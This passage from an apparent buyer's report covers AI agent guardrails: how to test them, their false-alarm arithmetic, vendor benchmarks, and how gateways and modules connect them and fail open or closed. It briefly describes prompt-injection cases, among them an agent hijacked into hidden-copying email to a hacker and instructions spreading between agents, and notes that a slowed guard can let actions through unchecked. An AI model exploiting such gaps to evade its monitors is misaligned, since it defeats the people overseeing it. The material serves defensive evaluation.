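Another objection is that a model used both to run the agent and to check it may make the same mistake twice. If it misunderstands the refund terms when it writes a reply, it may misunderstand them again when it judges that reply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. A different model is therefore likely to notice some things the original missed.

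Changing supplier may not help much if both models are among the strongest available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between models' mistakes in choosing the better of two answers, where 0 means the mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The correlation averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of their extra objections would be false alarms.

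Specialised guards are not automatically independent either. A company that runs its agent on gpt-oss may gain little independence by adding gpt-oss-safeguard, which is built from the same model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised judging models were cheaper and faster than general-purpose ones but made mistakes on the same cases.

A second check by the same model can still be useful. In the 2025 BELLS study, Mistral Large answered more than half of the prompts that it classified as harmful in a separate test. A second check would catch those cases, but it would miss violations of any rule that the model misapplied both times.

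Permission rules do not interpret language, so they do not misread it as a language model can. Their errors come from the people who write them and the data they receive. The same error recurs whenever the same conditions do, as with the Cedar rule that blocked a refund of exactly $500.

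## How buyers test guardrails and what the tests can show

Guards tend to do best on tests that their own developers wrote, and none of those tests includes the online shop's refund policy. The shop has to run its own test to find out whether a product will enforce the shop's rules. Many companies test informally. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and whose testing methods included quick "vibe checks". They also cite a study at Microsoft in which teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual checks, and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their systems.

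### A purchase test, step by step

The shop should start by writing down the rules that need judgment. In its refund policy, these are the three rules about what the agent tells customers. For each rule, staff define what counts as a violation and list the information the guard will need, such as the inspection record.

Next, staff collect cases. Most should come from several months of real conversations, with personal details removed if the test will send them to a supplier. Real violations are scarce, so staff will have to write some. They also need harmless replies that resemble violations, because these cause many of the false alarms. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar test that AWS built to check whether AI models can tell real software vulnerabilities from safe code that looks risky. The models raised many false alarms. Suppose the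 shop ends up with 6,000 harmless replies and 400 violations.

Two employees who know the policy then label each case separately, and a third settles disagreements. If the first two often disagree about a rule, the shop needs to rewrite it before using it to judge any product. Labels taken from existing datasets can be unreliable. For *Protect* (2025), Avinash, Pareek and Hada rechecked 48,218 texts, mostly from public safety datasets, and changed about 21% of the labels, nearly always from violation to harmless. They found that many of the original labels depended on keywords rather than context. A language model proposed the changes and people checked only samples, so the 21% isn't an exact error rate. Still, a guard that judged those texts correctly would have looked inaccurate when compared with the original labels.

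Recording the cause of each mistake also helps. Some teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had plenty of test results but couldn't improve their products because they couldn't tell whether the instructions, the retrieved material or the model had caused the mistakes.

The shop can give suppliers half of the cases to set up their products but should keep the other half hidden, because guards often do much worse on material they haven't seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones. The new prompts were also subtler, which probably explains part of the drop. In *GuardNet* (2026), a detector from Protect AI scored a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen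 prompts. *Gate AI* (2026), a seller's report, concludes that the well-known public datasets for prompt injection are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector, including the seller's own.

Choosing the hidden cases at random may not be enough. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets. Their AUROC (the ranking measure from the Lexsi Labs test) was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples than when they came from a dataset withheld from training. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells agent security, but the result is plausible because examples from one source share a style. The shop could therefore hide a whole month of conversations, or all those about one product line. It should also add new cases for later tests, because testing a hosted guard sends every case to the supplier's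 servers.

### Comparing products at the same false positive rate

Products have different default thresholds, so comparing recall alone can favour the one that flags the most. Suppose guard A catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies, while guard B catches 88% and wrongly flags 0.5%. Guard B might catch more violations than A if the buyer adjusted its threshold until it also flagged 4% of harmless replies.

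To make a fair comparison, the shop chooses a false positive rate it can tolerate, such as 0.5%. It adjusts each product on the visible cases until the product flags about 15 of the 3,000 harmless replies. It then leaves the settings alone and compares recall on the hidden cases. Small differences in recall may be due to chance. If a guard catches 180 of 200 hidden violations, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could easily be between 85% and 93%.

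Some products are hard to adjust this precisely. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages, converted the scores of four commercial services to a common scale. Microsoft's service returned whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's returned whole numbers from 0 to 3, and Lakera's returned one of five levels. Only OpenAI's gave a continuous score. With so few levels, a shop might have to choose between a false positive rate of 0.2% and one of 3%. Published figures often don't help either. *Gate AI* found that competitors published F1 and recall far more often than false positive rates.

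The shop should then run the best one or two products on live traffic and log their verdicts without blocking anything. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends doing this before turning on blocking. It also recommends checking that no part of the application can reach the model without going through the guard, and that the application stops safely if the guard fails.

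A silent run measures false alarms well because staff can review everything the guard flags. It can't measure recall well, because nobody can read all the messages the guard let through to find the few violations. The shop needs its labelled cases to measure recall.

Finally, the shop should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the guard, the shop changes its policy or a new main model starts writing the replies. Software can do much of this work. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) explains how developers can test a guardrail's settings against large public datasets on their own machines. The article is on the website of Red Hat, which sells guardrails. A shop could test its private cases the same way and learn more about how the guard handles its refund rule than it would from public datasets.

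### Why most alarms can be false

Techzine's *Check Point acquires Lakera for comprehensive AI security* reported in 2025 that Lakera's platform detected more than 98% of threats, with false positives below 0.5%. The figures appear to be the manufacturer's own, and the article doesn't describe the test behind them. The table shows what they would mean in use, assuming rates of exactly 98% and 0.5% and a million requests a day.

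| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 490,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | about 5,000 | 2% |

If a guard screens a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, there are 100 attacks a day. The guard catches 98 of them and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. At one minute each, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 85 hours, or a day's work for about 11 full-time employees. The two missed attacks would be among the nearly 995,000 requests that the guard let through.

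For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, one-fiftieth of the reported limit. Testing for such a low rate is also hard. As a rule of thumb, if a guard raises no false alarms in n harmless cases, its true false positive rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. To be reasonably sure of a rate below 0.5%, the shop would need 600 harmless cases without a false alarm. For a rate below 0.01%, it would need 30,000.

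Sellers can report high precision, the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks, by testing on a set with many attacks. NeuralTrust tested its detector in July 2026 on 21,600 prompts, half of them attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. At one setting it caught 91.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless prompts, which gave a precision of 97.8%. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is an attack, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.4%. Buyers can do this calculation because NeuralTrust publishes its false positive rate and the make-up of its test, but many sellers don't give enough information.

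When a guard checks every step of an agent's work, false alarms accumulate as they do over separate rules. If a harmless task has 50 steps and the guard makes independent mistakes at a rate of 0.5%, the chance that it wrongly stops the task is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Real mistakes probably aren't independent. If a customer's surname triggers the guard once, it may trigger it again at every step that includes the order record. Fewer than 22% of tasks would then stop, but the same customers would have trouble every time.

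A company can reduce false alarms by sending each alarm to a second, slower check, much as OpenAI uses a reasoning model to check content that small classifiers flag as suspicious. Suppose the second check dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones. About 250 false alarms and 93 real ones would remain each day, so 27% of the remaining alarms would be real. One employee could probably review them all. The benefit would be smaller if both checks made similar mistakes, as language models often do.

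### Tests of products that companies can buy

Tests of commercial products give very different results, partly because testers use different settings. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, compared nine guardrails in their default configurations on prompts that were about two-thirds legitimate and one-third malicious. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's guardrails all had an F1 above 80%. Of these three, Amazon's caught the largest number of malicious prompts, and Microsoft's never flagged a legitimate one. Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo flagged every prompt, and LLM Guard flagged none.

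A product that flags everything would still have an F1 of 50% on this mix of prompts, so a product could fail completely without the score alone showing it. NeMo's result also conflicts with the 2025 BELLS study, in which NeMo scored higher than the other specialised products. NeMo is a toolkit that developers are supposed to configure, so Wavestone's result probably reflects NeMo's default settings more than what it can do. At higher sensitivity settings, Amazon's and Google's products caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. Determined attackers can get past many filters even at strict settings.

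*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar range of products, but its researchers worked for Enkrypt AI and included that company's guardrail. The table gives weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The researchers compiled the sets of long prompts and advanced attacks themselves and took the other two attack sets from outside sources. The last column gives scores on harmless prompts.

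| Product | Long prompts | Advanced attacks | WildJailbreak | XTRAM | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.843 | 0.941 | 0.993 |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 0.840 | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.900 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.819 | 0.994 | 0.785 | 0.854 | 0.112 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.773 | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.816 | 0.995 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.432 | 0.706 | 0.608 | 0.702 | 0.998 |

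Enkrypt's guardrail had its clearest lead on the long prompts, which its own researchers built to expose other products' length limits. NeMo did better on WildJailbreak. The study discloses this, and its main argument is that no product does best on safety, usefulness and speed at once. For example, general-purpose models with detailed instructions often detected attacks well, but some took more than eight seconds per request when they reasoned first. Enkrypt's guardrail took about 0.05 seconds.

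Wavestone also ran automated attacks against the three cloud guardrails, including Microsoft's, and each blocked between 95% and 97% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the Enkrypt study, in which Microsoft's product scored close to zero on the advanced attacks. The two teams used different attacks and perhaps different features of the product, so a buyer cannot tell from either result how well the product would work in their own application.

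Another comparison, *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, casts doubt on the very low false positive rates that sellers report. It tests DKnownAI Guard against products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard ranked first, which isn't very informative because the report exists to present that product. It also had the best result of the four on harmless cases, but passed only 90.4% of them. Lakera's guardrail must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 9.6%, roughly twenty times the limit reported in 2025. Both figures could be accurate if the harmless cases in this test looked much more like attacks than ordinary traffic does.

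The testing laboratory SecureIQLab measured false alarms more independently, though for a related type of product. It sent the same 1,452 harmless requests to 12 web application firewalls. Four raised no false alarms, the median was nine, and the worst product flagged 275, or 18.9%. The laboratory also tested defences against prompt injection, where nine of the products scored 100% and the lowest score was 35%. But the language-model part of the test used only 35 harmless requests, so a product that passed all of them could still have a false positive rate of about 8%.

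Researchers at the European Commission built GuardBench from 40 datasets to compare guard models. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The test came from outside IBM, so the ranking is better evidence than a score on IBM's own data. But GuardBench tests whether guards detect harmful content rather than whether they enforce a customer's own rules, and most of its datasets already existed, so some guards may have been trained on them.

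Fewer comparisons cover agents. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* found that some open guards were promising at detecting prompt injection but left serious gaps in checking tool calls.

Some reviews that look like comparisons don't involve tests. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) uses public documents to assess 23 products for governing AI, and says it is neither a ranking nor a certification. Agent Security Index checks its listings against sellers' websites. In November 2026 it still marked the laboratory status of all 17 guardrails as "pending". Both can help a buyer make a shortlist, but they can't show how many violations a product would miss.

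Contracts can also stop buyers from sharing test results. Some software licences include a DeWitt clause, named after the database researcher David DeWitt, which forbids customers to publish performance tests without permission. A company that wants to share its results should check for such a clause before it signs. Independent testers can restrict the use of their documents too. SecureIQLab, for example, requires written consent to reproduce its test plan or use it in marketing.

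### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the argument applies easily to guards. Suppose half the guards on sale are good and half are poor. A good guard is worth $100,000 a year to a company and costs $70,000 to supply, while a poor one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000.

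At that price, suppliers of good guards lose money and leave the market. Buyers eventually realise that only poor guards remain, and then they will pay no more than $20,000. The good guards disappear even though companies would have paid more than the guards cost to supply.

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, applied this argument to security products in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). If customers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, they may as well buy the cheaper one, so suppliers have little reason to spend money on better protection.

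A test of cloud firewalls, another security product, fits this account. SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 firewalls that sellers marketed with similar claims, and their scores for stopping attacks ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%. On average, they scored 84.4% for ease of operation and 66.7% for security. Buyers can see for themselves whether a product is easy to manage, so sellers have more reason to improve that than detection. SecureIQLab sells reports and benefits if buyers distrust sellers' claims, but it paid for this test itself.

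The market for guards differs from Akerlof's because buyers can often try a guard before paying, and they can download an open-weight one and test it as much as they like. A large bank can test guards on its own labelled cases, much as a car buyer might bring a mechanic. Small companies are in a worse position because building a good test may cost more than a year's use of the guard.

Sellers may not know the quality of their own product either. A guard can be excellent at enforcing one customer's rules and poor at enforcing another's, and the seller finds out only when somebody tests it. Cheaper testing would solve this problem, but more disclosure by sellers would not.

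### What could help buyers judge quality

Shared tests spread the cost of testing over many buyers. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a test for products that check the traffic between applications and language models. The laboratory considered 18 products, including those from Check Point, Google, Palo Alto Networks and Lasso. Eight of the test's 32 scenarios contain harmless material that resembles an attack, such as order numbers that a guard might mistake for passwords.

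A product gets full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, and 25% for only logging it. Sellers can dispute their results, but they can withdraw only for limited reasons, such as the product not yet being on general sale. If a seller withdraws after testing, the laboratory lists its product as "Tested, not published", which makes a bad score harder to hide.

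SecureIQLab funds the test but sells suppliers the right to use their results in marketing. Suppliers with good scores are more likely to buy that right, so customers may hear mostly about good results. F5, for example, tells customers that adding its AI Guardrails raised its score for language-model security from 19% to 97% in SecureIQLab's evaluation.

A bigger limitation for the shop is that SecureIQLab tests each product's default settings, with no custom rules. It assesses how easily customers can write and manage policies, but not how accurately the product applies them. The test plan also leaves out products that only protect agents. AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for security tests, listed 20 July 2026 as the publication date in its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026).

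A shared test for configurable guards could give each product the same set of unfamiliar policies and keep the test cases secret until test day. Academic tests of custom policies already do something similar, but they mostly cover research models. The shared test's organisers would have to write new policies every year, because suppliers could otherwise train on the old ones.

Certification would be simpler for buyers, who would only have to look for a label, but it can also mislead them. Anderson warned that when suppliers choose and pay their evaluators, they look for the most lenient one. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found a bad case of this, in which websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known scheme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. A certificate for a guard would be more useful if it gave the recall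 and false positive rate for a named version, and expired when the supplier changed the model. AMTSO's approval doesn't provide this, because it covers how a laboratory runs a test and not the products.

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out which guards work. It could charge less to companies that use a good one, and other buyers could treat the price difference as some evidence of quality. But the insurer needs records of past losses to set those prices, and companies have used agents for only a short time. Many losses will also be too small to claim, such as the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay. Large losses could happen together, because one faulty update to a popular guard could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

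A warranty is a more direct signal of quality because the supplier pays for its guard's mistakes. Suppose a supplier pays $500 for every violation its guard misses, and a customer has 1,000 violations a year. A guard that catches 98% of them would cost its supplier $10,000 a year in payments, and one that catches 80% would cost $100,000. The supplier of the worse guard couldn't offer the same warranty at the same price.

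Such a warranty would be difficult to write. The supplier could avoid payments by flagging almost everything, so the contract would also need a limit on false alarms. Both sides would have to agree on who decides whether a reply broke the policy, and a vague policy would lead to frequent disputes. The customer could also make violations harder to detect by changing the rules. ZeroDrift and Meta, at least, don't accept that risk.

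A short contract might be more practical for now. It would let the customer leave without penalty if the guard's recall fell below an agreed level, or its false positive rate rose above one, on the customer's own hidden cases. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* also advises buyers to keep testing after purchase and to ask suppliers which datasets they trained on. Mindgard sells security testing, so it would profit from this advice, but the shop can follow most of it with its own staff and a few thousand labelled replies.

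## How guardrails are connected to agents and how hard they are to replace

A guard can stop an action only if it receives its details beforehand and the agent waits for the guard's decision. Both depend on how a company connects the guard to its agents, which also affects how easily the company can change suppliers.

### Six ways to connect a guardrail

Gartner's guide to guardian agents lists six approaches, which customers can combine. The table draws on a summary in The Hacker News by Orchid Security, which has some interest in pointing out what other products miss.

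| Approach | Information it gets | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate oversight platform | Logs and events from many agents | Usually little, because it mainly reports | Harm that happens before anyone acts on the report |
| Gateway | Traffic that passes through it | Requests and replies in that traffic | Traffic that takes another route |
| Module inside the agent platform | The agent's steps on that platform | A tool call just before it runs | Agents on other platforms |
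| Extension of the workflow system | Tasks that agents hand to each other | A step in a shared workflow | Agents outside the workflow |
| Mixed local and cloud checks | Activity on a device, plus analysis in the cloud | Actions on that device, with less delay | Devices without the local software |
| Shared standards | Nothing by themselves; they let products exchange data and verdicts | Nothing by themselves | Platforms that don't support them |

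A gateway is the easiest of these to understand, but a developer can bypass it by connecting an agent directly to the payment system. Some gateways also don't check certain traffic, such as uploaded files. Mixed checks avoid sending everything to one place, but they are harder to manage. Cisco, for example, offers a guardrail that applies fixed rules on the customer's machine, and the customer can add remote inspection and checks by a language model. Shared standards are the least developed approach. Gartner says connecting products across agent platforms remains difficult because standard interfaces are lacking.

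### One tool call through a gateway and another through a module

Suppose the online shop's agent runs on Amazon's cloud and asks to refund $60 for the cracked kettle. AWS's gateway intercepts the request before it reaches the refund tool. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes what happens next. A small program called an interceptor swaps the agent's credentials for more limited ones and adds information to the request, which here could include the inspection result. The Cedar permission rules then check the expanded request. If they allow it, the gateway calls the tool, and a second interceptor can filter the tool's response before it reaches the agent.

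The order matters because a rule about inspections works only if the first interceptor has already added the result.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, shows how a module works. In a preview feature, it sends each proposed tool call to an outside guard before running it. In an example from Microsoft, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent prepares a message with a hidden copy to a hacker's address. Copilot Studio sends the guard the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's explanation for choosing the email tool, and the proposed recipients. The guard flags the hidden address as a violation of the rules. Microsoft says Copilot Studio then stops the agent and notifies the user. Copilot Studio doesn't use the outside guard for older "classic" agents.

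Guards that use this connection don't all check the same things. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* says that its product analyses only the tool's name and inputs, although it receives the rest. Zenity says that its product also analyses the conversation and earlier results. If the shop allows invoices to go only to an address the customer gave in the conversation, CrowdStrike's connector can't check that rule, while Zenity's at least has the necessary information. Copilot Studio accepts only a verdict to allow or block, so if a company sets CrowdStrike's product to mask card numbers, the connector reports the violation but lets the call through with the numbers unmasked.

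### Checks inside agents and between them

A company may need checks in more than one place when several agents work together. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-layer design from Oracle. The local layer inside each agent checks for hostile instructions in users' messages and tool results, and for actions the user didn't ask for. The system layer checks messages between agents. Developers write a charter for each agent that sets out its role, what it may receive and send, and which abilities it may use. Code enforces the permitted routes and message formats, and a language model checks whether the content fits the charter.

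With GPT-5.6-Terra running the agents, 27.1% of attacks succeeded without a guard. The rate fell to 7.8% with the local layer alone, 22.0% with the system layer alone and 4.8% with both. These averages understate the value of the system layer, because more than half of the attacks came from tests with a single agent. In a test where hostile instructions spread from one agent to another, the local layer reduced the success rate only from 24.0% to 23.8%, while the system layer reduced it to 11.1%.

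In one case, a request to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for the records of every student. The local layer allowed it, but the system layer blocked it because it went beyond the agent's charter.

The local layer needs access to the agent's software, so the shop couldn't add it to a courier's agent. The shop could only check the messages to and from that agent, whichever guard it bought.

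### Blocking first or reviewing afterwards

LiteLLM, an AI gateway that supports guards from many suppliers, can run a check at four points, according to its *Guardrails* documentation. The check can finish before the main model starts, run at the same time as the model, examine the reply before the customer gets it, or only write a verdict in the log afterwards. If the check and the model run at the same time, the company pays for the model's answer even when the guard rejects the request. A check that only writes to the log adds no delay, but it can't block a request or a reply.

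Whether a guardrail should check an agent's action beforehand or review it afterwards depends mostly on whether the company can undo the action. For example, a shop can correct a wrong label on an order the next day, so a later review is enough. But it can't recall an email that contains another customer's address, so the guardrail has to check the email before the agent sends it.

Besides blocking an action, MAS-Guard can return feedback so that the agent corrects itself, or pause until the user confirms. If its checks give different verdicts, the strictest one applies. Gartner recommends stricter controls as agents become more independent, according to ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*. An agent that only summarises documents needs light controls, while one that acts alone needs continuous monitoring and a way to stop it quickly.

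### What happens when the guard fails

A guard can crash, time out or return an answer that the gateway can't use. The company has to choose whether the agent then stops (failing closed) or continues unchecked (failing open).

Suppliers have chosen different defaults for what happens when a guard doesn't respond, even on the same gateway. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a guard that has 30 seconds to answer before LiteLLM lets the request through. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a setup in which requests are blocked if LiteLLM can't reach the guard. LangWatch, another gateway, also blocks by default. A company that replaced Vigil Guard with Cygnal and kept the default settings would go from blocking requests to letting them through when the guard doesn't respond, without changing any of its rules.

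Copilot Studio waits one second for an outside guard to respond, then runs the tool by default. Customers can choose to block the tool instead, but the documentation is inconsistent about whether that setting covers late responses. CrowdStrike and one part of Microsoft's instructions say it does, but according to a note further down in those instructions, Copilot Studio runs the tool after one second. The safest way to find out is to delay the guard's response in a test and see whether the tool still runs.

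Suppose a guard fails to answer 0.1% of the time. If the agent continues, a company that makes a million checks a month will have 1,000 unchecked actions. If the agent stops, and the failures are independent, the share of 50-step tasks that stop is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

In practice, guard failures tend to cluster in outages, so a system that fails closed would work normally on most days and then stop every agent at once. If it fails open, an attacker who can slow the guard down, perhaps with a very long message, might get an action through unchecked.

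The shop could use different settings for different actions, blocking refunds while the guard is down but still letting the agent search the help pages. It can also limit the damage with rules in the payment system itself. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, recommends that systems receiving agents' requests check authorisation themselves, according to Market Business News. Gartner says companies should monitor their guardian agents in real time and keep logs that nobody can alter, according to IT Brew. Those logs would help the shop find the actions that went through unchecked.

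### How much delay the checks add

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, measured the delay from a small guard with 2 billion parameters. The guard first selects one of 73 policies, then judges the action under it, and separately decides whether the agent may go ahead. All this took about 240 milliseconds (ms) on average on one graphics processor, and one review in 20 took more than 350 ms. If an agent takes 50 steps and waits for a full review at each, the reviews add

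50 × 0.24 seconds = 12 seconds

Fifty checks at 50 ms each take 2.5 seconds in total. That is slightly faster than Jev-Guard, which needs 58 ms for a single safety judgment. Many guards are much slower. Based on Li and colleagues' measurements, 50 checks would take about 65 seconds with DynaGuard-8B and about seven minutes with a small general-purpose model that reasons before it answers.

The table shows how the arrangement of the checks changes the total for a task of 50 steps. The totals are based on the assumption that coded rules take almost no time, which is realistic because those in Hu and colleagues' test took about 0.01 ms.

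| Arrangement | 240 ms per check | 50 ms per check |
|---|---|---|
| One check at every step | 12 s | 2.5 s |
| Three checks at every step, one after another | 36 s | 7.5 s |
| Three checks at every step, in parallel | 12 s | 2.5 s |
| Code settles 40 steps, and the guard checks the other 10 | 2.4 s | 0.5 s |
| The guard checks only the 5 steps that change something | 1.2 s | 0.25 s |

Sorting cases before sending them to a language model saves the most time when code can settle most of them. *Guardian Agent*, a page of unofficial notes on Gartner's guide, says Gartner recommends applying exact rules first, then statistical monitoring of the agent's behaviour, and then using a language model to judge what is left. Ambiguous or high-stakes cases can go straight to the model.

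Parallel checks help only within a step, because an agent usually needs the result of one step before it can start the next. They also need enough computing power to run at the same time. MAS-Guard runs its local checks in parallel and skips any that don't apply. For example, it doesn't check whether the user authorised an action that only reads data.

Checking only the actions that change something is the fastest arrangement, but it misses the risks of actions that only read data. Looking up a customer's record, for example, may expose private data or bring hostile instructions into the conversation. A company that doesn't check these lookups should at least run a quick check for prompt injection on whatever the agent reads.

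A company using Jev-Guard could also save time by waiting only for the decision on whether the agent may act, and letting the more detailed judgment under the selected policy finish later. The decision takes about 75 ms, which would add less than four seconds over 50 steps. It doesn't use the detailed judgment, so customers who write their own rules by editing one of the 73 policies don't change which actions are allowed or blocked. For example, a shop that tightened its refund rule this way would get new warnings but no new blocks.

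In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Jev-Guard's permission check averaged 1.33 seconds per ordinary task, against 4.80 seconds for a general-purpose language model. The agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with the language model, a difference that could be due to chance. The test can't show which guard protects better, because the attacks failed even without a guard. A customer waiting in a chat would probably notice the extra seconds, but nobody would in an overnight job.

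### What ties a customer to a supplier

Replacing a guard can mean moving the company's rules, examples and records as well as its software.

*Rule formats.* Cedar is open source, so in principle another system could run a rule that compares a refund with a limit. But AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* includes an example rule that blocks violent content by calling Amazon's content filter. Another supplier would have to replace that filter and choose a new threshold. AWS says it also checks rules against the descriptions of the customer's tools, so the rules would have to be rewritten for a system with different tool names.

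The shop can take its own labelled test cases to another supplier. It may not be able to take a classifier that the current supplier trained on them, or corrections that staff made in that supplier's software, unless the contract allows it.

An auditor may ask for logs from before the switch, so the shop has to export them in a readable form or keep paying the old supplier for access.

A gateway makes connectors fairly easy to change. On LiteLLM, a developer switches suppliers by naming the new one in a settings file and adding its access key. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists guards from Pangea, Palo Alto Networks and Pillar Security, among others. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* explains that Fiddler connects through a general interface that any guard supplier can use. Some settings don't carry over, though. LiteLLM can keep tool results out of the text it sends to Amazon's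 guardrails, but the same setting has no effect on Lasso's product or Google's Model Armor. A company that switches might therefore send customer records to a supplier it never meant to share them with. Using a gateway also makes the company dependent on it, and the gateway may be harder to replace than the guard.

Support managers learn which of a guard's alarms are usually false and which need a call to the customer. They have to learn this again when the guard is replaced, even if the new one is more accurate overall.

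For most companies, replacing the connector is probably the smallest part of the work of switching guardrails. They can reduce the rest of the work by keeping their own copies of the rules, test cases and logs from the start.

### Whether plain-language policies make switching easier

A policy written in ordinary language is easy to move to another guard, because any guard that takes custom policies can accept the same text, but the new guard may interpret it differently. Even a single guard can change its verdicts when the same rules are reordered, as DynaGuard-8B did in Li and colleagues' test.

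Jev-Guard judges separately whether an action complies with a rule and whether it is safe. Hu and colleagues found that these judgments can reflect different interpretations of the same rule. When the researchers shortened a company's data retention limit from 90 days to 30, the safety judgment changed correctly in all six cases that now broke the rule, but the compliance judgment changed in none of them.

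Two equally accurate guards can therefore disagree often. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens in

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of cases. Guards often make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. Still, the shop could switch to a guard with the same measured accuracy and find that different customers' messages are blocked the next morning.

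A company that writes its rules in plain language can move them to another guard without rewriting them, but it still has to test them. Its labelled test cases may be more valuable than the policy text, because they record how the company wants the guard to decide doubtful cases. Rules about amounts and dates move more reliably when they are written as program code. For example, a Cedar rule should produce the same decision on any system that runs Cedar and supplies the same data.

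### A trial migration

If the shop wants to replace the guard that checks its agent's replies, it first exports its rules, labelled cases and logs, and tests the new guard on cases that the supplier hasn't seen. It then runs both guards on live traffic, with the old guard still blocking replies and the new one only recording its verdicts.

AWS offers this kind of trial for rules in its own gateway. A new rule runs in log-only mode beside the active ones, and AWS counts the requests for which the rule would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero, the rule wouldn't block current traffic, but it may never have matched anything. AWS reports matches separately, so staff can tell. It assesses each trial rule on its own, so it can miss the effect of turning on two new rules together.

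The shop could test a guard from another supplier in LiteLLM's log-only mode. It should first change the setting that, by default, skips the guard's check of the agent's reply when the guard has flagged the customer's message. Otherwise, the trial would have no verdicts on replies in some of the conversations that matter most.

If the agent sends 10,000 replies in two weeks and the guards disagree on 3% of them, staff have 300 cases to read, which takes five hours at a minute each. These cases show which rules need clearer wording or another example. Staff should also read a sample of the cases where the guards agree, because both guards could be wrong.

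The shop can then start acting on the new guard's decisions in low-risk conversations, such as questions about opening hours, and move on to refunds once those go well. Before each stage, it should disconnect the guard to check that the agent stops or continues as intended. Keeping the old guard available through a busy period, such as Christmas, costs more but lets the shop switch back quickly.

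### Who gains from each place of control

If companies put most of their controls in gateways, gateway suppliers benefit. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateways* lists three kinds of supplier: companies that already manage software connections, AI platforms with built-in gateways, and makers of purpose-built open-source products. A gateway helps a small specialist reach customers easily, but it also lets those customers replace the specialist easily, which makes it hard for the specialist to charge a high price.

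If control ends up with agent platforms, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Salesforce can decide what information an outside guard receives and how long it has to answer. Copilot Studio's one-second limit already rules out guards that take several seconds to reason. According to Quickenden, Gartner's October ranking of platforms for managing agents defines them as central software that combines security, governance and cost controls and works wherever the agents run. IBM joined Microsoft among the leaders (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026, *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*). If these platforms work across clouds as well as Gartner's definition requires, customers will have less need for a separate neutral layer.

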